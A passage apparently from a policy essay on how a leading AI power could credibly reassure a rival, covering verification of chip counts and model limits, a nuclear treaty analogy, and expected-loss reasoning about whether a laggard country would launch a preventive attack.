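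Rivals could check some of these promises more easily than others. They can read a law, and the host country can count the chips in its data centres. It is much harder to show that an AI system can't or won't help with an attack, and that nobody has secretly retrained it since the inspection. The United States would also have to show that it had no other advanced AI, which might require tracking computing power across the country. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure China could also reveal how to build better models.

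Limits on AI systems are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles were. Fujimoto and Benz describe a treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test can show how an AI system will behave in war. The measures a rival can verify are therefore mostly ones a future government could reverse, and the rival can't verify the technical limits that would bind that government most tightly. Chips held abroad come closest to being both visible to the rival and a serious loss for the leader if it broke its commitments, provided it keeps enough of them there.

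Imperfect reassurance could still prevent a war. In the example above, a laggard that sees a 50 percent chance of a jump expects to lose 55 points by waiting, so it launches an attack that is sure to work. This loss assumes the leader would certainly use a decisive advantage to dominate the laggard. If the laggard puts that chance at 60 percent, its expected loss from waiting falls to 37 points, and it does better not to attack.

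The promise may not have to last forever either. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect to catch up, and would then need to trust the leader only until it did. A country six months behind has to trust the leader for much less time than one that never expects to catch up.
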